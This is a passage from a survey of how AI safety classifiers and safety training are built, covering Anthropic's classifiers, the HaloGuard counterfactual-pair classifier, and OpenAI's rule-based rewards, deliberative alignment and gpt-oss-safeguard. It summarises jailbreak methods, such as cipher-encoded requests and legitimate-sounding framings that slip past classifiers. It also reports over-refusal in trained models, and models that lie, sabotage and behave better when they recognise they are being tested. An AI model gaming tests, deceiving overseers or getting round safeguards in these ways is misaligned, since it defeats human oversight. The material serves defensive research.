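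Anthropic said in August that it had rewritten the biology classifier's constitution over several weeks, consulting experts inside and outside the company. The main work was describing permitted uses in detail, and the earlier experiments had also shown how much the rules defining harmless content matter. Constantin reported that the rewrite reduced the number of biology requests passed to the weaker model by about 85%. That figure measures only how often the safeguard triggers, so it does not show whether the new version misses more harmful requests.

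New attacks call for a different kind of update. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed one in *Rapid Response*, before Anthropic published its classifiers. They looked for ways to block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples, rather than trying to build a defence that nobody could break. A language model receives an observed attack and writes many similar ones, and the developer trains a safeguard on them. The most effective method they tested trained an input classifier this way, and it worked better against further attacks of the same kind than against unfamiliar variants.

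This method needs only a few recorded attacks and generates the rest, much as Markov and colleagues had done with GPT-3. Somebody must still notice the first attack, so a developer has to monitor how people use the model.

More recently, Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new classifier blocked one jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. That technique had led the United States to impose export controls. The figure covers only this technique, so it provides little evidence of how well the classifier would handle new ones.

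Anthropic has also begun to use Claude to find misuse in real conversations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a short instruction for Claude to judge, after each response, whether the conversation involves a harmful request and how urgently a person should review it. At a false positive rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with another model, so they don't account for harm that both models missed. The researchers say the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods missed and has helped them improve their other classifiers. This suggests that real examples of misuse are still useful to Anthropic, even though it can generate examples on demand.

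### What the helpful-only model leaves behind

Anthropic's method avoids several problems with collecting real harmful examples. Nobody has to search users' conversations for weapons recipes, and workers do not have to read thousands of disturbing passages to label them, because the rules and prompts supply the labels. However, the helpful-only model generated new harmful answers, which the developer had to store for training. A leak of that dataset could be as serious as a leak of answers from real conversations with the same technical detail.

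Testing produced more such text. Sharma and colleagues drew their grading lists from helpful-only models' answers to the target questions. They limited the danger by choosing questions they did not consider hazardous in themselves. Cunningham and colleagues tested their probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to obtain weapons information. All came from participants whose work had never been used to train classifiers, which implies that other participants' exchanges had. The later classifiers may therefore have been trained partly on recorded attacks, though these came from paid testers, not criminals.

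The helpful-only model is a hazard because anyone with access to it can ask for answers that the dataset does not contain. The risk grows with the model's ability. According to Constantin, Anthropic says Fable 5 can beat experts on some biology tasks and found that it could significantly help a would-be weapon maker. A helpful-only version of such a model would presumably write more dangerous training examples than Claude 3.5 could. A developer might therefore generate the examples with a weaker model, provided that its answers resemble what the protected model would write. A developer could also steer an ordinary model's activations towards harmful answers, as Deshpande and colleagues did, but this still produces harmful text.

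### Could the harmful answers be wrong or incomplete?

A stolen dataset would be much less useful if an output classifier could learn equally well from recipes with false quantities or missing steps. The 2025 method gives some reason to think this is possible. The constitution defines harm mainly by topic, and the published filtering step removes refusals but not scientific errors. Claude 3.5 sometimes made mistakes, so the classifiers probably already learned from some faulty instructions.

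Sharma and colleagues also found that training on automated attacks made the classifiers worse when the attacks produced answers that did not address the original question. They then kept only attacks whose answers overlapped enough with a helpful-only model's reply. The drop in performance is only indirect evidence about inaccurate text. An off-topic answer has a misleading label, but an answer that stays on topic and gives the wrong temperature still looks like the answers that the classifier must block.

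If redaction leaves blanks where the quantities should be in every harmful example, the classifier may learn to detect the blanks and could then miss a complete recipe. Replacing each detail with a plausible false one would avoid this, but an expert would have to check that a reader could not easily correct the errors. Some answers are also dangerous because of the general approach they reveal, which changing the numbers would not hide.

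In the successor system, Cunningham and colleagues found that their standard input classifier also worked well as an exchange classifier, with no special training for that role. Examples of harmful requests may therefore give a classifier much of what it needs to judge answers in context. This evidence is inconclusive because the input classifier's published prompt covers both sides of a conversation, so the classifier's training data may have included earlier answers.

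A direct test would be to train one output classifier on accurate answers, another on versions with false details and a third on redacted versions. Researchers could then compare how well each detects answers from real jailbreaks at the same false positive rate. The experiment and its test set would need accurate answers, but later developers might be able to train without them.

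## HaloGuard: pairs of prompts that differ only in intent

Anthropic's experiments showed that well-chosen harmless examples help a classifier catch more attacks. HaloGuard, an open input classifier that the company Astroware released in July 2026, uses Anthropic's method of generating training data from a constitution and adds a harmless twin for every kind of harmful request in its rules. The twin keeps the topic and much of the vocabulary but has a legitimate purpose.

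### Why a classifier learns keywords

A classifier learns the keyword shortcut because it lowers the loss. Suppose the word "accelerant" (a substance that helps a fire spread) appears in the training data only in requests for help with arson. The classifier can then bring the loss on those texts, −log p, close to zero by giving a high score to any text that contains the word.

Now add a twin that contains the same word and has the label "harmless". A classifier that relies only on the words the two texts share must give both the same score p, so its loss on the pair is

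−log p − log(1 − p).

This loss is smallest at p = 0.5, where it equals about 1.39, the same as guessing. To do better, the classifier has to use something that differs between the two texts. A counterfactual pair therefore makes the shared features useless as a shortcut, but it also teaches the classifier to rely on whatever the writer changed.

One of HaloGuard's rules on arson covers choosing and using accelerants. It lists terms that harmful and legitimate requests share: "accelerant", "flammable liquid", "pour pattern" and "ignition point". It also lists the harmless uses that a classifier would most easily confuse with arson, such as analysing a fire investigation report, detecting accelerants in a forensic laboratory and lighting a campfire. A harmful request under this rule might ask which accelerant and pour pattern would destroy a building fastest. The harmless request paired with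 it might use the same keywords but come from an investigator who wants to know what the pour pattern on a burnt floor reveals about the accelerant.

### From film reviews to contrast sets

The technique comes from research on film reviews. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid online workers to turn positive reviews into negative ones, and negative into positive, without making unnecessary changes. A simple word-based classifier trained on 1,707 original reviews correctly classified 80% of other originals but only 51% of the rewritten ones, about the same as guessing. It had learned, for instance, that "horror" signals a bad review and "romantic" a good one.

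The workers had left these words alone, since a horror film can be good. In the combined data, the words appeared with both labels and stopped being useful clues. The classifier trained on both kinds of review correctly labeled 84% of the originals and 87% of the rewritten ones. Using twice as many original reviews instead raised the score on rewritten ones to only 54%, so the improvement did not come simply from more data.

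BERT, a language model already trained on a large amount of general text, depended much less on the shortcut, but pairs still helped it with unfamiliar material. Its accuracy on Amazon reviews was 85.1% when trained on pairs and 80.0% when trained on the same number of original reviews. On reviews like the originals, however, training on pairs lowered its accuracy from 90.2% to 88.5%. Kaushik and colleagues also found that BERT could tell original reviews from rewritten ones 77% of the time, so the editing left traces.

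Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, used the same idea for testing. Experts made small changes to items from ten test datasets, usually so that the correct answer changed. The similar items produced this way, with their correct labels, form a contrast set, and a model counts as consistent only if it labels every item in the set correctly. A classifier that flags every mention of an accelerant would get half of each arson pair right but would never be consistent. Models scored up to 25% lower on the contrast sets than on the original tests. A good score is weaker evidence than a bad one, because experts can't write every possible variation.

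### Where pairs helped with hate speech, and where they did not

A film's genre is a poor guide to its quality, so removing it as a clue does no damage. Hate speech is harder because words for groups of people are part of what makes a remark hateful, yet they also appear in harmless posts, including complaints about abuse. In *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) trained BERT with and without edited texts to detect sexism and hate speech. As in *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?* (2021), they replaced some of the original texts with edited ones so that both training sets were the same size.

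The tests used posts from other datasets that mention gender or group identity, and HateCheck, a suite of 3,728 test cases built around known difficulties. F1 in this table is averaged over the harmful and harmless classes. Each cell gives the result without edited texts, then with them.

| Test | F1 | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism, posts mentioning gender | 0.57 → 0.65 | 16% → 37% | 64% → 33% |
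| Hate speech, posts mentioning identity | 0.60 → 0.65 | 36% → 43% | 44% → 24% |
| Sexism, HateCheck | 0.49 → 0.53 | 32% → 49% | 57% → 41% |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | 0.67 → 0.88 | 24% → 8% | 35% → 13% |

The edited texts improved F1 and reduced missed harm in all four tests, but they increased false alarms in three, probably because of the choice of edits. An easy way to make a sexist sentence harmless is to delete "women". The word then appears only in the harmful half, so the pair strengthens the shortcut it was supposed to remove. On HateCheck, Sen and colleagues found the most false alarms when all the edits changed gender or identity words. For hate speech, mixing these with other edits, such as adding "not", reduced false alarms without lowering F1.

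The exception in the last row fits this explanation. More than half of the hate-speech edits changed emotional words, and BERT learned to accept sentences such as "I absolutely adore Muslims".

### Human edits and model edits

HaloGuard's twins come from language models, so it matters whether models can write good pairs. *People Make Better Edits* (Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2023) compared human edits with edits by ChatGPT and two smaller models, Flan-T5 and Polyjuice. The researchers trained classifiers on equal amounts of data and tested them on several datasets from other sources. Human edits worked best for hate speech, and a mixture of human and model edits worked best for sexism. ChatGPT's edits came a close second overall, while the smaller models' edits helped little. On data like their training set, classifiers trained with human edits did worse than those trained without edits,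 as BERT had on film reviews.

Many of the model edits failed because the edited text still deserved its original label. Flan-T5, for example, turned "Men are more willing to take risks than women" into a claim that men are less willing, which is still a sexist generalisation. Two of the researchers checked 600 model edits by hand and found that 14% of ChatGPT's sexism edits and 42% of its hate-speech edits had this problem. The training data nevertheless gave every edit the opposite label from its original. Sen and colleagues concluded that people still had to check the results. Today's models would probably make fewer such mistakes, but a wrong label is especially harmful in a pair because it trains the classifier to treat a trivial change as decisive.

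Larger edits sometimes work better than small ones. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) had a model make larger, more natural changes to texts, and the resulting pairs outperformed human-made ones in some tests of sentiment classification. HaloGuard also makes large changes, rewriting the whole request to fit a new purpose.

### How HaloGuard builds its training data

HaloGuard's constitution has 46 rule files, divided into 2,940 subcategories. Of these files, 29 describe harmful requests and 17 describe ordinary ones, such as help with cooking or programming. Of the 1,259,451 prompts in the finished dataset, 35.0% are harmful, 47.9% are harmless but close to the boundary, and 17.2% are ordinary. The developers include ordinary prompts because a classifier trained on too little everyday text starts to flag harmless requests that are far from the boundary.

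Every harmful subcategory in the rules has a harmless counterpart, and the software that compiles the rules reports an error if one is missing. Each counterpart approaches the topic from one of nine legitimate angles, including law, history, journalism and forensic work. Its specification names four to six real statutes, cases, agencies or similar references, and forbids operational detail. A language model then writes a harmful prompt and its harmless counterpart together, in the same style. Both prompts keep the sensitive vocabulary, which avoids the mistake of deleting "women" from only one side.

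The one-to-one rule applies to subcategories, not to every prompt. Of the at least 623,000 prompts in the pool from which the developers compiled the dataset, 231,231 had a recorded partner. The developers kept each prompt in the same split as its partner, its translations and its other variants, so that half of a pair could not appear in training and the other half in a test.

A stated legitimate purpose may also give the classifier a shortcut. The page for the smaller model, Astroware's *HaloGuard 1.0-0.8B*, gives two sample questions about chlorine gas. One asks how to make it at home to hurt people in an office. The other asks, "for a history class", what an international weapons inspectorate found about its use in Syria. The model classifies both correctly, but it could do so by noticing the history class or the name of the inspectorate, and an attacker could add either to a harmful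 request. The developers try to prevent such shortcuts by using the same framings, including educational pretexts and role-play, in both harmful and harmless prompts.

An early version of the classifier learned a new shortcut. The developers had translated only the harmful prompts into other languages, so it treated non-Latin writing as a sign of danger. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. The developers then translated both halves of each pair, which reduced the problem but did not remove it. In a multilingual evaluation, the smaller model still wrongly flagged 68.5% of harmless prompts in Indian languages and Nepali, and 62.7% of those in Southeast Asian languages.

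Astroware's *HaloGuard 1.0-4B*, the page for the larger model, attributes this to thin coverage of harmful requests in these languages. The company's figures make that explanation doubtful, because harmful prompts made up 28.7% of the Indian-language data but only 25.4% of the Chinese, Japanese and Korean data, where the false positive rate was 22.5%.

### Test results

The results below come from Astroware's tests of its own product. On seven public benchmarks, the smaller HaloGuard model averaged an F1 of 90.9 on a scale from 0 to 100. The best rival, which is about nine times as large, averaged 87.0. The paper gives the larger HaloGuard model's average as 92.0 in one passage and 92.1 in another.

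The company's documents differ more seriously on the larger model's errors. In one set of figures, its false positive rate is 4.7% and its false negative rate is 7.7%; in another, they are 3.5% and 9.6%. The smaller model's rates were 4.3% and 9.5%. On the first set, the larger model therefore misses less harm but raises slightly more false alarms. On the second, its only advantage is fewer false alarms. Astroware acknowledges part of the discrepancy and suggests the 3.5% may be a mistake.

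None of these results isolates the effect of the pairs. The company did not publish a comparison with the same model trained without them, or a score for consistency across pairs of the kind Gardner and colleagues proposed. The nearest evidence comes from an earlier model, Astroware's *Halo4B-guard-alpha*. The company further trained an existing guard, Qwen3Guard-4B, on data generated from a constitution and on attacks found by people rewarded for getting past it. The average F1 rose only from 85.8 to 86.5. Qwen3Guard-4B had already been through safety training, which left less room for improvement, and the test does not separate the effect of the pairs from that of the other data.

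The earlier model's page also casts doubt on some of HaloGuard's margins. It lists an F1 of 81.9 for Qwen3Guard-4B on ToxicChat, the collection of real chatbot messages, but the HaloGuard comparison reports 69.5 for what appears to be the same model. Qwen3Guard has a middle category for controversial requests, so the difference may depend on whether the tester counted these as harmful. If the higher score is used, the larger HaloGuard's lead on this benchmark shrinks from 15 points to less than 3.

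### Are the benchmark labels wrong?

Astroware argues that many of HaloGuard's apparent misses are labelling errors in the benchmarks. The company reviewed 1,420 of the smaller model's failures against HaloGuard's constitution and judged the benchmark label wrong in 51.5% of them. The proportion was 77% among missed harms and 3% among false alarms. Prompts labelled harmful in the benchmarks included "Tell me a joke about men" and "Write a plan for world domination". With the disputed labels corrected, the false negative rate falls from 9.5% to 3.1% and F1 rises to 95.3.

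The examples are persuasive, and some benchmark labels are surely wrong. The corrected score is still too favourable, because the company reviewed only the cases HaloGuard had failed. If a benchmark wrongly labels a joke harmful and HaloGuard flags it too, the error counts as a success and nobody corrects it. The company also judged the labels by the rules that had generated HaloGuard's training data, so the review partly measured whether the model had learned those rules. The rival models' scores were not corrected in the same way, so comparing them with HaloGuard's 95.3 is unfair.

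### What the rules needed besides rules

HaloGuard's constitution determines the topics, the labels and the twins, but the generator also imitates prompts from outside the constitution, which weakens the evidence that written rules are enough to train a safeguard. Before writing a pair, the generator retrieves examples of similar requests and copies their length, tone and vocabulary. The developers drew these examples from collections that included about 50,000 prompts from WildGuard's data, 5,000 from ToxicChat and 11,000 variants of unsafe test questions. Some were messages from real users, and many were harmful. The developers used the imported prompts mainly as models of style, but also used some as difficult harmless examples.

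Imitating the style of prompts from the benchmark collections may account for part of the results. The smaller model's largest leads over the best rival were 7.9 points on ToxicChat and 7.0 on WildGuard's test set, and some of its training prompts were modeled on the training portions of both collections. The developers say they never used the test portions, but a classifier still has an easier task when its training prompts resemble those in the test. On the first Aegis benchmark, whose training data had supplied far fewer prompts to imitate, the smaller model was 4.7 points behind the leader.

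The pairs did not remove the need for harmful text either. The dataset contains 440,545 harmful prompts, and training on only the harmless prompt from each pair would teach the opposite shortcut, that a question about accelerants is always safe. The prompts are only requests, so a developer who wanted to build an output classifier from pairs would have to generate harmful answers as well.

Rules also work only if the model applying them is capable enough. Gardner and colleagues warned that automatically editing an item so that its correct label changes usually "presupposes a model that can already perform the intended task". HaloGuard's generator must be able to recognise a request for help with arson before it can write one, and must also recognise what would make the twin harmless. The constitution defines the boundary between harmful and harmless requests, but much of what the generator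 has learned about both comes from its earlier training.

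## OpenAI's written safety policies: learning from a description

HaloGuard's developers had to turn their rules into more than 440,000 harmful prompts to train a classifier. For several of its safeguards, OpenAI has tried having a language model work directly from the written policy. In one method a grader applies the policy while scoring answers, in another the assistant learns the policy during training, and in a third a classifier reads the policy alongside each text it checks. These methods reduce human labelling, but the first two, which are training methods, still used harmful prompts, and one of them also used harmful answers.

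### An early method that used one sentence

Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, gave language models nothing but a short description of unwanted text. They first tested whether the models could recognise such text. A program put each text in quotation marks, added a question such as "Does the above text contain a threat?" and looked at how likely the model thought "Yes" and "No" were as the next word. The estimated probability that text x has attribute y was

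p(y | x) = P(Yes) / [P(Yes) + P(No)].

Nobody had trained these models to moderate text. The test covered six attributes, including toxicity, threats and profanity. Perspective API, a service that scores comments for toxicity, had rated the texts for each attribute. The researchers took the 10,000 texts it rated most likely to have the attribute and the 10,000 it rated least likely. The smallest model, a version of GPT-2, did no better than chance. The largest GPT-2 classified 72.7% of the texts correctly on average. The largest T5 model, which has 11 billion parameters, classified 87.3% correctly. Choosing texts from the two extremes made the task easier. The researchers also used 2,000 examples to set the threshold, so labels played a small part.

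Their second method, self-debiasing, uses the same knowledge while the model is writing. The model predicts each next word twice, once from the text so far and once with an added sentence such as "The following text contains a threat". A word that becomes more likely with the added sentence is probably part of what the developer wants to avoid. If Δ is the word's ordinary probability minus its probability with the added sentence, the new probability is proportional to

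α(Δ) × p(w | x), where α(Δ) = 1 if Δ ≥ 0 and e^(λΔ) if Δ < 0.

Suppose an insult has a probability of 0.02 normally and 0.10 after the added sentence, so Δ is −0.08. With λ = 10, the insult keeps about 45% of its original weight. With λ = 100, it would keep almost none, but the researchers set a minimum of 1%. Words keep their full weight if the added sentence does not make them more likely.

On 1,225 prompts chosen because they tend to provoke toxic text, the largest GPT-2 showed each unwanted attribute in 39.4% of its continuations on average. Self-debiasing reduced this to 28.8% with λ = 10 and 17.6% with λ = 100, though the stronger setting made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. Further training on 10,000 non-toxic documents reduced it only to 32.8%, so a one-sentence description of the harm reduced unwanted text more than a large set of safe examples. Human raters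 found fewer problems overall but a similar improvement with the stronger setting, from 25.2% to 12.7%. The method still failed on some prompts, including one where the model repeated a death threat word for word both with and without self-debiasing.

Self-debiasing needs no harmful dataset, and the model never writes the harmful version. But it has to predict that version at every step, so the method depends on a model that can produce offensive text.

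### Rule-based rewards: a policy split into small questions

OpenAI's later methods apply much longer policies. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, found that language models judged single statements more accurately than they applied a whole policy at once. The researchers therefore split the policy into propositions about an answer, such as "contains a short apology", "criticises the user" or "complies with at least part of the request". Rules then rank combinations of these propositions for each type of request. The best answer to a request for criminal advice is a brief refusal without a lecture. A request for self-harm methods should get a sympathetic refusal, and a harmless question about self-harm should get a full answer.

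A grader model reads the request and the answer and estimates the probability that each proposition is true. These probabilities, and a few combinations of them, are the features φ_i. For a prompt p and an answer c, the reward is

R(p, c) = R_helpful(p, c) + Σ w_i × φ_i(p, c), summed over the features,

where R_helpful comes from a reward model trained only on comparisons of helpfulness. There are 18 to 23 features, depending on the type of request. To find the weights w_i, the researchers took pairs in which the rules rank answer a above answer b, and minimised

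max(0, 1 + R(p, b) − R(p, a)).

This loss is zero when the better answer scores at least one point more than the worse one. If the helpfulness model gives a bomb recipe 2 points and a polite refusal 0.5, the loss is 2.5. If the fitted weights then subtract 2 points from the recipe for its forbidden content and add 1 to the refusal, the scores become 0 and 1.5, and the loss falls to zero.

The researchers labelled only 518 model-written answers by hand and used them to improve the grader's instructions. Fitting the weights took a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per category were enough.

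The method used more harmful text than a reader would guess from the number 518. The researchers also had 6,700 conversations, some ending in a harmful request, which they selected with a classifier trained similarly to the Moderation endpoint. A helpful-only model then wrote four answers to each prompt. Where the right response was a firm refusal, one of the four was meant to contain the forbidden content. The training set had 2,537 such prompts, which implies about 2,500 harmful answers.

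A developer might not need most of those answers, because they mainly served to fit the weights. Mu and colleagues also tried setting the weights by hand. The resulting models generally refused more harmless requests than the model with fitted weights. But one of them was about as safe as a model trained on human labels and refused far fewer harmless requests than that model did.

The main comparison used three versions of a large model. The last column covers real ChatGPT conversations from WildChat, a public collection, filtered for unsafe prompts.

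| Safety training | Safe answers (human evaluation) | Harmless requests answered (human evaluation) | Safe answers on WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 69.3% |
| Human labels | 100% | 84.7% | 99.8% |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 96.0% |

Mu and colleagues prefer the rule-based model because it balances safety and usefulness best, with a combined F1 of 97.1 against 91.7 for the model trained on human labels. A developer who worries most about missed harm could reasonably choose the human-label model, because it gave unsafe answers on WildChat only 0.2% of the time, compared with 4% for the rule-based model. Those WildChat figures come from the grader's own propositions, which were also used to train the rule-based model and could favour it, but the human-label model also ranked first under Llama Guard 2.

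Human labels also caused problems. Some annotators preferred answers that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help users in other countries. The first model trained on the human data refused every harmless request in the test, because too few of the comparisons showed a needless refusal as the worse answer. The team had to add such refusals by hand. A written rule against needless refusals applies whenever the model produces one in training, even if nobody collected an example.

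### Deliberative alignment: teaching the assistant the policy

Rule-based rewards train the assistant with a score, without showing it the policy behind that score. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a method that teaches the policy directly to reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes the process, which starts from a model trained to be helpful without any safety data.

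The developers start with prompts sorted by safety category. For each prompt, they put the relevant part of the policy in the model's instructions and have the model write a chain of thought and an answer. Because the model can read the policy, its reasoning tends to refer to it. A second model, which also has the policy, scores the results, and the developers discard those with low scores.

They then delete the policy from the instructions and train the model on the remaining prompt, reasoning and answer. The model must now cite the policy in its reasoning without being able to read it, so it gradually learns the policy's content. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model answers more prompts and the same judge model, which has access to the policy, supplies the reward. No person writes or labels an answer at any stage.

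In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wrote in a simple letter-substitution cipher to ask o1 how to take payments that the police could not trace. The model decoded the message, worked out that the policy forbids help with evading the law, and refused. A classifier trained on plain English might have missed the request.

The o1 system card (OpenAI, 2024) compares o1 with its predecessor, GPT-4o. On a difficult set of forbidden requests, the share of safe answers rose from 71.3% to 92%. On toxic conversations from WildChat, it rose from 94.5% to 98%. o1 also answered slightly more of the harmless questions in XSTest, a set designed to provoke needless refusals. With prompts that combined text and images, the share of safe answers fell from 99% to 96%, but the share of harmless prompts answered rose from 48% to 96%. Because o1 differs from GPT-4o in much more than its safety training, the gains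 cannot be credited to the policy text alone.

The method still needs harmful requests. OpenAI required enough of them, sorted by category, to cover its policies. Most of the answers in the first training stage should be harmless, because the model was given the policy when it wrote them and the judge removed bad ones. During reinforcement learning the model may still write some harmful answers, which the judge then penalises, but the developer doesn't need to keep them.

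Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, rebuilt the process with open models and relied on existing harm data in two places. They took their prompts from STAR-41K, a dataset with labelled harmful requests on subjects from harassment to privacy violations, and used Llama Guard 3 as the judge to filter the answers.

### Does the training carry over to unfamiliar requests?

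OpenAI says that deliberative alignment generalises strongly to safety situations unlike those in training, but its announcement gives no figures for this. In *On Deliberative Alignment*, Mowshowitz points out that the jailbreaks in OpenAI's tests were designed against models without this training, so attackers may find new ones that exploit the chain of thought.

Pathmanathan and Huang tested their models on three sets of attack prompts that did not overlap with the training data. Seven reasoning models (1.5 to 70 billion parameters) acted as teachers and wrote the training answers. Six other models (0.5 to 14 billion) were the students trained on those answers, so some teachers were smaller than their students. The students learned to reason about safety but still gave unsafe answers, and a stronger teacher did not always produce a safer student. When the researchers sampled eight answers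 to each prompt, more than half the answers were safe for many of the prompts that had first produced an unsafe one.

The unsafe answers also resembled what the student would have written before the safety training. The researchers reduced successful attacks by 28% to 35% on average by choosing, from eight answers, the one whose internal representation was least like the original model's. The student seems to have learned the policy without losing its older habits. OpenAI's models learned from their own reasoning and are far larger, so they may have less of this weakness.

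A later study applied the method to scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* describes training two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about a general set of rules against scheming. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* reports that o3's rate of covert actions, such as lying and sabotage, fell from 13.0% to 0.4% across 26 evaluations.

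Apollo Research, which carried out the study with OpenAI, argues that this kind of training is useful only if it generalises far beyond its training cases and works even when a model does not suspect a test. However, The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that the models often recognised they were being tested, and that the researchers found this recognition itself lowered the rate of scheming. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use.

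### gpt-oss-safeguard: reading the policy at the time of use

A model that has memorised a policy must be retrained when the policy changes. In October 2025 OpenAI released two open models that avoid this retraining. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the developer supplies a policy with the text to be checked, and the model reasons about whether the text breaks the policy. To change what the model blocks, the developer edits the policy.

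OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) compares the two models with the general-purpose gpt-oss models they came from, with the larger GPT-5, and with Safety Reasoner, a similar classifier that OpenAI uses internally. In the first test, each model received several policies at once, and its answer counted as correct only if it was right for every policy. The other two tests used ToxicChat and the public part of OpenAI's 2022 moderation data.

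| Model | Right on every policy | 2022 moderation data, F1 | ToxicChat, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7 | 75.9 |

The figures in the first column look poor partly because the test is strict. A model that judged each of ten policies correctly 93% of the time would get all ten right in only 48% of cases if its mistakes were independent. Still, a company enforcing several policies with a single call to the model should expect frequent errors.

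The ToxicChat result is more encouraging. OpenAI gave both versions of gpt-oss-safeguard a short handwritten prompt, and both scored higher than the 72.1 that Lin and colleagues had reached by training a small classifier on about 5,000 real chatbot messages. A developer with a good enough model can now match an older result without collecting the examples. But because the new models are much larger and more capable, the comparison doesn't show that a description is more useful than 5,000 examples.

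OpenAI says a dedicated classifier trained on tens of thousands of carefully labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and suggests training one for more complex risks. In the cyberattack tests described earlier, prompted models matched the best trained probes in Kramár and colleagues' study but not in Alfano and colleagues'.

The other limitation is that reasoning about every message takes too much time and computing power for a large service. OpenAI therefore uses smaller, faster classifiers to decide which content Safety Reasoner should examine. Harmful text that these classifiers miss may never reach the model that reads the policy.

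### Policies the classifier has not seen before

The public benchmarks are a weak test of whether a model follows the policy it is given. Most policies forbid threats and hate speech, so a model could score well by ignoring the policy and relying on its general idea of harm. A better test would apply different policies to the same content. For example, a restaurant's website may allow a photograph of a glass of wine that a children's website would forbid. A classifier with fixed categories must classify the photograph the same way for both sites, so it would get one of them wrong.

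*PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) applies this test to image classifiers. Its benchmark measures how often a model correctly changes its verdict when one policy allows an image and another forbids it. It also tests models on policy definitions held out of training, so researchers can tell whether a classifier has learned to read policies or has only learned the ones it was shown.

Several other benchmarks test how models apply written rules to text. *SafePyramid* (2026) tests classifiers, including gpt-oss-safeguard and DynaGuard, by giving each one its policy in the prompt. DynaGuard is a smaller model that checks a conversation against a numbered list of rules. *Reasoning over Boundaries* tests assistants instead of classifiers, using 1,500 prompts and 103 specifications written for five settings. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) covers AI agents. It contains 59,997 pairs,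 each made up of a policy and a record of what an agent did, and compares a small guard model built for the task with general safety classifiers and prompted frontier models.

A model's ability to apply a written policy comes partly from training. Given the same policies, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard was right on every policy 13.8 percentage points more often than the model it came from. The classifiers in *PolicyShiftGuard* are also trained on one group of policies before they are applied to new ones. A developer who uses such a model may need no examples for a new rule, but only because someone else has already trained the model to apply other rules.

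### What the words have to refer to

A single line in a policy can forbid instructions for making nerve agents. A model needs some prior knowledge of chemistry to apply that line to a recipe that never names its product. The line mainly identifies something the model can already recognise, and the model probably learned the chemistry in pretraining.

The results so far fit this explanation. When Schick and colleagues asked about "toxic language" without defining it, the smaller models did no better than chance, while the larger ones did reasonably well. The accuracy of Mu and colleagues' grader rose from 44% with the smallest model to 94% with the largest. They also chose a helpful-only model as the grader because it identified forbidden content more precisely. However, larger models understand language better in general, so their success does not prove that they needed to have read more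 harmful text.

Schick and colleagues measured how often three models preferred the more stereotyped of two similar sentences, where 50% would mean no preference. Self-debiasing lowered the figure by 6.7 points for RoBERTa and by 3.7 and 3.3 points for two versions of BERT. They suggest that RoBERTa gained more because its training data contained more biased web text, which helped it recognise bias. But RoBERTa also started further from 50%. As a share of the original distance, the improvement was 43% for RoBERTa and about 35% for the others, a much smaller difference that could have other causes.

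A description can also define something new by combining familiar ideas. A model needs no examples to apply a shop's rule against discussing a competitor's prices, even if no such rule appeared in its training data. Most changes in a policy benchmark are probably of this kind, so a good score would show that a model can follow a new rule, but not that it can learn about an unfamiliar harm from a description. Researchers could test for that ability with harms that appeared after a model's training data ended, such as new slang for a drug. They could give one classifier only the term, another an explanation of it and a third a set of labelled messages. If the classifier given the explanation did as well as the one given labelled messages, the explanation would have taught the model what it needed.

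Teaching a model a policy also seems to take more than training it on text about good conduct. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that the effect of training on documents about aligned behaviour faded in tests that were less like the documents. Deliberative alignment also has the model practise applying its rules to particular requests, which requires a supply of such requests.

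According to the o1 system card, OpenAI also tried to limit harmful text in the pretraining data by filtering it with its Moderation API and other safety classifiers. Such a filter can remove explicit material but leave news reports, court cases and textbooks that explain what a crime involves, which may be enough for a model to understand a policy. The Moderation API itself was built with the older approach, in which OpenAI trained it to recognise harm from tens of thousands of labelled examples.

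## Detecting child abuse images with models trained on substitute tasks

Researchers who build detectors for child sexual abuse images have far less choice about their training data than OpenAI and Anthropic, which could decide how much harmful text to collect or generate, because possessing even one abuse image is a crime for almost everyone. Since at least 2010, most of these researchers have trained models on legal images and then relied on the police to test them on abuse images.

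### Known images and new ones

A platform doesn't need a trained classifier to find abuse images that the police already know about. Hash matching turns each file into a short code, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of confirmed abuse images. DCMS's *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (2026), a UK government press release, explains that a platform can then remove a match without anyone having to look at it.

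Hash matching misses images that nobody has reported before, and it can also miss a known image that has been slightly changed. *Minimizing Risk Through Minimizing Model-Data Interaction* (Coelho, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers can fool even newer hashes designed to survive such changes, and can sometimes recover details of the original picture from the hashes.

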